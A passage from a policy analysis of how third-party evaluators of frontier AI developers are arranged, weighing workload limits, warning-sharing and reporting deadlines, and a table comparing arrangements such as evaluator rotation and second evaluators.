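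But directors can pad their hours, and one who spends 15 days on site may still read very little. A high minimum could also make evaluation too expensive for a small developer. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, adopted a milder rule in 2024 that would have made large audit firms disclose workload figures for their partners and managers, but withdrew it in early 2025. Such disclosure would let a developer's board see that its evaluator was overstretched before the evaluator missed something.

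Letting evaluators share warnings would address blind spots, not workload. Anthropic's draft bill would create one route for warnings by requiring evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then alert other developers. But the deadline starts too late. If METR found such a risk in the first week of an eight-week assessment, it could wait more than seven weeks before reporting it.

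California's ASSURE Act would instead require developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within an hour if lives were at imminent risk. A developer cannot report an incident it has not recognised, so evaluators would still need permission to report incidents themselves. A legal right of access would stop developers from responding to such reports by showing evaluators less or ending the arrangement.

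### What each arrangement helps and harms

| Arrangement | Overload | Imitation | Common blind spots | Dependence on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on seats or clients | Helps, but misses other work | Helps | Helps if there are enough experts | Worsens: fewer other clients |
| Dedicated team | Helps if the evaluator hires enough staff | Helps a little | Little effect if teams share tests | Worsens: closer ties to the company |
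| Government evaluators in every company | Worsens if staff are few | Worsens: one set of expectations | Worsens: one set of tests | Helps |
| Private evaluators assigned by the state | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if their methods differ | Helps |
| Regular change of evaluator | Worsens while the new team learns | Worsens: habits move between rivals | Helps if methods differ | Helps |
| Second evaluator, same methods | Worsens: uses scarce staff | Little effect | Helps only with mistakes in running tests | Helps a little |
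| Second evaluator, different methods | Worsens: uses scarce staff | Helps | Helps most | Helps |
| Public register of roles and hours | Helps if someone acts on it | Makes links visible | Makes shared evaluators visible | Helps reveal conflicts |
| Minimum hours per developer | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Permission to share warnings | Worsens briefly: several urgent checks at once | Worsens if everyone copies a poor fix | Helps | Worsens if developers can restrict access in response |
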